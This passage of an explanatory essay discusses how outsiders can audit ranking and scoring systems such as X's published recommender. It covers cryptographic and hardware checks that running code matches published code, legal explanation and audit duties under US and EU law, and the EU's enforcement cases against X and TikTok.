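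An auditor could use the small model to rehearse an audit. For example, she could change one post in a user's history and see how the predictions change, or find out how many pairs of original and altered histories she would need to detect a given effect. Her results would describe the small model, and the larger one might behave differently.

*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists other gaps in the August release:

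- the production ranker's trained weights
- the instructions for Grox, the system that classifies posts
- some of the safety rules, and several cutoffs for how severe a violation must be, which X replaced with 9.99
- the code that assembles each user's history of actions
- the auction that chooses advertisements

Some of these omissions have an obvious reason, since a spammer who knew the exact cutoff could stay just below it. But an auditor can't judge how often the filters remove legitimate posts unless she knows the cutoff or can test the classifier. The December release also omits one of the switches that control a rule Mick found, under which posts that fish for replies earn no points for replies. He thought the rule was probably active but could not confirm it.

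X now offers some users limited information about their individual results. They can download a file showing which visibility-limiting labels X has applied to their account and posts over the past month. An author could learn from it that X had labelled some of her posts as spam. But the file contains totals, so she may not learn which posts they were, and she can't use it to find out why an unlabelled post got a low score.

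### Whether the published code is the code that runs

Everything an auditor learns from a repository depends on X using what it has published. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning from *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, that outsiders can't confirm this. Messing saw no sign in 2023 that the files were fake, but a company could publish genuine code and run it with different settings.

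Outside tests can sometimes expose a mismatch between the published code and the system X runs. The published code removes posts that contain words a user has muted. If a test account keeps receiving such posts, either the filter doesn't run as published or something else adds posts afterwards. But if the account never receives them, that doesn't prove that X runs the rest of the code as published.

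Cryptography can provide stronger evidence. The simplest tool is a *commitment*. X would combine its weights w with a long random number r and publish

c = H(w, r)

H is a *hash function*, which turns any file into a short string. In practice, nobody can find two files that produce the same string. Without the random number r, outsiders could try likely weights until the string matched. If X later shows an auditor w and r, she can recompute c and confirm that these are the weights X committed to, but not that X used them.

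A *zero-knowledge proof* can also show that. It is a file that lets a reader check that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it. X could prove that it knows weights matching c, and that these weights turn a post's predicted probabilities into the score it reported. To create the proof, software rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations and shows that they all hold. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes far more computing than the original calculation.

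Proving the weighted sum would take little computation, since it needs only a few dozen multiplications. Proving the network that predicts the probabilities would take much more. In 2024 Chen and colleagues described ZKML, a system that could produce proofs for several realistic networks, including the one behind Twitter's recommendations. In the same year, another system, zkLLM, proved one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Proofs for a ranker are therefore possible, but not for every post. If each took a minute, the 1,500 candidates for a single feed would take 25 hours.

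An auditor could demand proofs for a random sample of feeds instead of all of them. X could publish a commitment to each feed on delivery, covering the user's history, the candidates and the scores. It would have to do this before it knew which feeds the auditor would pick. As with the loan applications, 300 random checks would probably be enough to catch X if it used different weights in 1 per cent of feeds.

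*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZKAudit, which also covers training. The operator publishes commitments to its training data and its model, with a proof that training on that data produced the model. The auditor can then request a calculation on either, such as the gap in average scores between two groups, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. The operator must reveal the network's design, but not its weights or the training data.

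Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommenders. Proving the training of a large ranker would take much more computation, because the proof has to cover every step. Kaizen, another system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image network with 10 million weights, so 100,000 steps would take almost three years. A platform that retrains its ranker often could more realistically commit to each finished model and prove only how it uses that model.

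A proof can show that X calculated a score correctly from a given history, but not that the history was complete or that X considered every post it should have. A user could check part of this by comparing the committed feed with what appeared on her screen. A proof also doesn't make the network easier to understand, so the auditor would know which model ranked a post but not what it had learned about pregnancy or politics.

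*Secure hardware* is an alternative that needs less computation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, compute a hash of it and sign the hash with a key built into the chip. An auditor who has built the same program from the public code can compare the two hashes. The processor runs the program at nearly its normal speed, so this could cover every feed. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and the chips would be in the platform's buildings. Anyone who has the key can sign a false hash, and in 2025 researchers with physical access to a server extracted such a key from an Intel processor, using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars.

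The remaining option is to give auditors access. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Elon Musk promised in July 2026 to publish all of X's code and invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matches it. A reviewer could choose some of the previous day's feeds at random, run the published code on the stored inputs and compare the scores. Because X prevents candidate posts from influencing one another's predictions, she could recalculate the prediction for one post without rebuilding the whole list.

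However, the reviewer would need more than the code and the trained model. The settings in the 2025 system could differ between groups of users in an experiment, and X had an option to vary the ranking weights at random for each user and day. Bekavac and Mayer also point out that Grok might label the same post differently if run again. The reviewer would therefore need the labels, settings and random numbers that X used at the time, and X would have to start storing them before she arrived.

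## What the law asks for: reasons or tests

X published its code voluntarily and could choose what to leave out. Lenders, employers and large platforms also have legal duties, which leave them less choice. A law may require an operator to explain a decision to the person affected, which is difficult with a deep network. It may instead require measurements of a system's effects on people, which are possible with any kind of model.

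### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not accept a low score as a reason. The official commentary says the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the lender has to tell her, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how the factor counted against her, and the commentary advises against listing more than four reasons.

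The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons: the lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. In the earlier loan example, comparison with the average applicant made missed payments the main reason for the refusal and low income the second. Suppose the applicants who only just passed had an average income of 31, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 35. Compared with them, the refused applicant lost 0.9 points for missed payments, 0.2 for the debt ratio and 0.04 for income, so the debt ratio replaces low income as the second reason.

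A deep network doesn't give separate points for each factor. The commentary allows other methods that produce similar results, so the lender could use SHAP, or change one factor at a time and rerun the network. The second method can also go wrong if an applicant has two serious faults and either would be enough for a refusal. Correcting one at a time leaves the refusal in place, and the lender might conclude that neither mattered. The lender has to try correcting them together as well.

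In May 2022 the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, warned in a circular that a lender cannot use the complexity of its model as an excuse for vague or inaccurate reasons. A footnote added that explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance quickly, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so lenders have it with or without the circular. A lender with a deep network can meet this duty without explaining the whole network if it can show that the short list of reasons is right for each refused applicant.

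### The logic of an Austrian credit score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too weak. As the Swiss legal site CDBF reports, a court in Vienna held that the customer should receive at least the data used, the formula behind the score and the values the firm had assigned. The court also asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law requires.

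The main test in the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling of 27 February 2025 is whether the explanation enables the person to understand and challenge the automated decision, as set out in the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", a phrase from the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The customer should learn which personal data the firm used and how much different data would have changed the result.

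Publishing a linear model's weights, as the French benefits agency did, would not be enough to satisfy the law, which weakens one argument for readable models. The operator still has to translate the weights into an explanation, although that explanation can be exact.

An operator with a deep network can list the data the network used and rerun it with different data to find, for example, that the customer would have passed without one unpaid bill. This addresses whether different data would have changed the decision, but it may not explain the principles applied, since the operator may not know what the network has learned.

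An operator can't avoid the duty to explain a decision just by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. An expert working for the court could then check whether the explanation matches the model, which the customer could not do alone.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions with serious effects that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system. Such systems include many that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions with little or no human involvement, so Article 86 adds most where a caseworker decides with the help of a score.

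A bank could describe the system's role without understanding the network, for instance by saying that its staff refuse nearly everyone with a score below 600. Explaining the main elements of the decision is harder if the score determined it. Much like Dun & Bradstreet, the bank would then need reliable statements about what would have changed the score.

The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems of these kinds to 2 December 2027. The postponement applies to the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

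### New York's count of who gets through

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires no reasons for individual decisions. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

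impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

An employer can meet this duty with a deep network as easily as with a linear model, since the auditor only needs to know each person's outcome and group. The law sets no minimum ratio. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies with Local Law 144 by publishing the number, even if using the tool breaks other laws.

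Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and those with unfavourable audit results have a reason to decide that it doesn't.

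The city did little to check compliance, and its failures had nothing to do with unreadable models. In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department mostly waited for complaints and received only two in about two years. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline to ask about such tools, staff misdirected three quarters of the calls.

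### Five articles of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) combines both kinds of duty. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five of its articles matter most for ranking:

| Article | What the platform must do | Can it do so with a deep network? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Describe the main parameters of its recommender system in plain language, and let users switch between any options it offers | Yes, if a general description is enough |
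| 34 | Assess each year the risks its service creates, for example to elections, public health and children | Yes, by measuring effects |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm | Yes, but the auditor has to test the system |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of the recommender that does not use profiling | Yes, for example a chronological feed |
| 40 | Give regulators and researchers access to data, and explain its systems to regulators who ask | Yes for data, only partly for explanations |

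*Profiling* here means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as her interests. Under Article 35, the platform must also take effective measures against the risks it finds.

Bekavac and Mayer explain that Article 40 lets regulators demand an account of the design and logic of a recommender system, and lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study the risks. The article does not mention source code or exclude it. Article 40(12) separately gives qualified researchers access to data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts.

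Article 27 comes closest to requiring reasons, but it concerns the system in general, not one person's feed. A platform can name the kinds of signal that matter, such as likes and viewing time, without knowing how its network combines them. Such descriptions are not always reliable. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of TikTok's explanations for individual videos. For accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos with "You commented on similar videos".

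A court can often spot a breach of Article 38 by looking at the user interface. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes a case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta over the option to avoid profiling. Meta had to change the interfaces of Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands. The case concerned how users could choose a feed without profiling, so nobody had to explain the ranking network.

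### What the first auditors checked

Before the audits began, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that the DSA lacked concrete guidelines for them. This could allow what they called "audit-washing", where platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate. The Commission later issued rules on procedure, but these require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and leave much to the auditor's judgement.

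Solarova and colleagues compared four of the first reports, which came out in late 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG had audited TikTok. Both firms followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing. Under it, auditors inspect documents, interview staff, watch procedures and repeat some of them to confirm that a company's controls exist and work. This method makes sense for an approval process that stays the same until someone changes it, but a recommender system may be retrained every day.

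The reports differ most clearly on Article 27(3), which deals with users' options:

- On YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an influence. It did not report how large the influence was.
- On Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that users could find and change the options. The two reports are almost identical, although the platforms are not.
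- On TikTok, KPMG could not establish that changing the options had altered the recommendations properly throughout the period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems.

TikTok received a negative conclusion and the other three platforms received positive ones. Solarova and colleagues observe that the auditor that admitted the limits of its evidence reached the harsher verdict, while the favourable verdicts rested on claims with little published support. The confidential reports may contain more evidence, but readers of the public versions can't tell whether TikTok's controls were worse or its auditor was more careful.

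The auditors also found it easier to confirm that there was an option for a feed without profiling than to show that this feed used no profiling. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulated-user audits for questions like this. An auditor could give two accounts opposite histories, select the feed without profiling on both, and check whether the posts shown to them differ more than the posts shown to two accounts with the same history. She would have to repeat the test during the year.

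### The fine on X

The Commission can also investigate platforms itself. On 5 December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, its first fine under the DSA. A committee of the US House of Representatives first published the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) in January 2026. According to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026), the Commission published its own decision in May. The table gives the three grounds for the fine, with some of the evidence from the decision and Fabbri's analysis.

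| Ground | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The blue "verified" checkmark deceives users (Article 25) | Staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing an account, and more than half of users in a survey misunderstood the checkmark |
| The archive of advertisements is hard to search and incomplete (Article 39) | Every search took at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and the archive held only 58 per cent of the advertisements shown to a sample of French users |
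| X obstructs researchers who want public data (Article 40(12)) | X had rejected 95.8 per cent of applications by May 2024, and its terms banned scraping |

The Commission ran searches to find out why they were slow. It found that the search tool made the user's browser check for a result 100 times, at two seconds each, even if the report was empty.

Only the first ground involves ranking. X shows paying subscribers' replies more prominently, and the Commission argued that this made the checkmark more deceptive, because readers would assume the replies had earned that prominence. The Commission cited X's own help page to establish that the boost existed. It did not need to know how large the boost was or which part of the code applied it. It also interviewed a former employee about an internal warning that the new checkmarks could confuse people. X told the Commission that it had never tested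 how users understood the checkmarks.

Fabbri concludes that researchers without confidential information could in principle have reached most of the same results, but he expects harder cases, such as showing that a feed is addictive, to need other methods. The fine could still be overturned, because X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US government applied in September to support X's case.

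### TikTok's rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the feed can lead users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Its preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately, as Article 34 requires, nor took effective measures against it under Article 35. TikTok has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026), and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

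*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company had recognised part of the problem. TikTok described how repeated videos on one theme might harm users even if each video followed its rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a broad category of "online engagement risks", which also included dangerous challenges. It rated the whole category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

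The main safeguard is software designed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos. TikTok did not disclose how much repetition the software allows. As evidence for the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this is the wrong measure, because the safeguard applies to videos that TikTok permits. The number of removals doesn't measure whether users still get five videos in a row on the same subject. TikTok could have counted such runs with and without the safeguard, even if it understood little about its ranking network.

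*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission's investigators examined what the feed shows. They obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of earlier audits, but adds that a platform's support can make findings more precise and help establish causes.

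One of the Commission's preliminary findings concerns how TikTok's system works internally. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), pressing "Not interested" may not be enough because the algorithm gives priority to viewing time. Internal documents or tests with accounts could support this claim about which input counts more, without anyone reading the network's weights. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

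The simulated users of Kaplan and colleagues provide some independent evidence, but it is mixed. The button usually made a topic rarer until the accounts began watching that topic again. The Commission's officials, who were describing other subjects, told reporters that the button stops working after a while.

TikTok may have had better evidence than either. Martin mentions an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which described a control group of about 10 per cent of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users would show how much the changes helped. But such a trial leaves people without a safeguard that the company believes they may need. The control group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and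 suicide.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, to stop using viewing time as a signal, to make the controls easier to find and to test the algorithm regularly. TikTok could delete viewing time from the recorded histories and retrain its network without knowing how the network uses it. But the network might still infer viewing time from the times at which a person opened successive videos. Someone would have to test the new feed by counting how often similar videos still follow one another.
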